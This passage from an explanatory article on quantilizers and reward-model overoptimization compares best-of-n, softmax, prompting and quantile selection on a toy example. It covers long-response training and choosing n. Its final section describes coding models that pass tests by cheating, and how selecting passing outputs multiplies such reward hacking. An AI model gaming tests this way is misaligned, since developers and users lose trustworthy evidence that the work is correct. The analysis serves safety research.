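| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The first proxy overrates rare outputs, and the second overrates the most common one. Imitation has an expected true utility of 0.31. Softmax represents training the weights. A family of policies represents prompting, and these policies can only shift probability towards one end of the list or the other, by a limited amount.

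With the first proxy, softmax rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 at β = 20. Best-of-n reaches 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as n grows. Prompting ends at 0.60, because its limits stop it from concentrating on output 5. With the second proxy, softmax and best-of-n get worse from the start, and prompting ends at 0.04, so its limits do not protect against an error close to the model's normal behaviour.

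Wahi doesn't include a quantilizer, but the numbers are easy to work out. The average size of the error under γ is 0.054 for the first proxy and 0.458 for the second. Designers who know these figures, and use the rule for choosing q from the budget, get these results:

| Proxy | Best q | Guaranteed value | Actual true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Second | 0.995 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

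With the first proxy, the quantilizer does better than softmax or best-of-n at their peaks, because it drops outputs 1 and 2 while keeping the overrated outputs rare. With the second proxy, the rule leads to something very close to imitation. The example is tiny and assumes that the designers know k exactly, which is the hard part in practice.

Developers often combine methods, and the limits on how much each method can raise a response's probability then multiply, as they do in repeated rounds of filtering. If a new prompt has already made a response 50 times as likely, best-of-10 can make it 500 times as likely as it was originally. The same applies to the method in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which reduced reward hacking in mathematics and questions about images by adjusting how varied the reference model's responses are and combining several reward models with tuned weights.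 Designers who want a guarantee from such a method have to measure the density ratio against the distribution they trust.

### Training a quantilizer

Developers could avoid drawing many responses for every prompt by training a model to imitate the selected responses, as Carey did with game recordings. However, the cap wouldn't apply to the model's imitation errors.

Sriraman and Block's objective could also be the reward in reinforcement learning. This is feasible in principle because a language model gives the exact probability of any response it writes, so the density ratio is easy to compute. But training uses only the responses the model samples. Suppose the model gives some response a probability of one in a million, and γ gives it 10⁻²⁰. The penalty averages about R/1,000,000, which is too small to affect training noticeably, yet the largest density ratio is 10¹⁴. An average such as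 the KL divergence is much easier to estimate and control than a maximum.

The cap is even harder to keep for long responses. A model writes a response in small pieces called tokens. If training makes each token of a 1,000-token response 1% more likely than under γ, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as likely.

Sampling at the time of use avoids both problems, because best-of-n and the recipe in the table stay within their caps however the reward model scores the outputs. The extra computation may well be worthwhile for high-stakes decisions.

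### The temptation to select harder

The reward model's score, which developers can see, nearly always improves when they raise n. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) tested three reference models on GSM8K and found that the score kept rising with n while accuracy peaked and then fell. To decide when to stop, developers therefore need an independent measure of accuracy, which is easy to get for school mathematics but hard for advice or long research tasks. The right n may also differ from one prompt to the next.

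Even an independent measure can miss the danger that quantilizers are meant to limit. Suppose one response in 100,000 is disastrous and scores higher than all the others. Best-of-10 returns it about once in 10,000 prompts, and best-of-1,000 about once in 100. A developer who tries both on 50 prompts will probably see no disaster from either, and will see better scores from best-of-1,000.

### A flawed reference model

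Staying close to γ helps little if γ is already bad. With Wahi's second proxy, for instance, the reward model overrates something the reference model does half the time.

Reference models may also have learned to cheat in earlier training. Suppose a coding model solves a task honestly in 20% of its attempts, passes the tests by cheating in 5% and fails in the rest. If developers keep only the attempts that pass, 20% of those they keep are cheats. If the model solves a harder task honestly in only 1% of attempts and still cheats in 5%, 83% of those they keep are cheats. This is the same problem as the brick tower, except that the harmful route is common from the start.

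Developers could use a version of the model from before the training that taught it to cheat, though that version would probably also solve fewer tasks honestly. If they know how the model cheats, they can remove the opportunity. Wahi points out that an agent with no access to the stored answers can't copy them, whether its developers trained it, prompted it or selected among its outputs.
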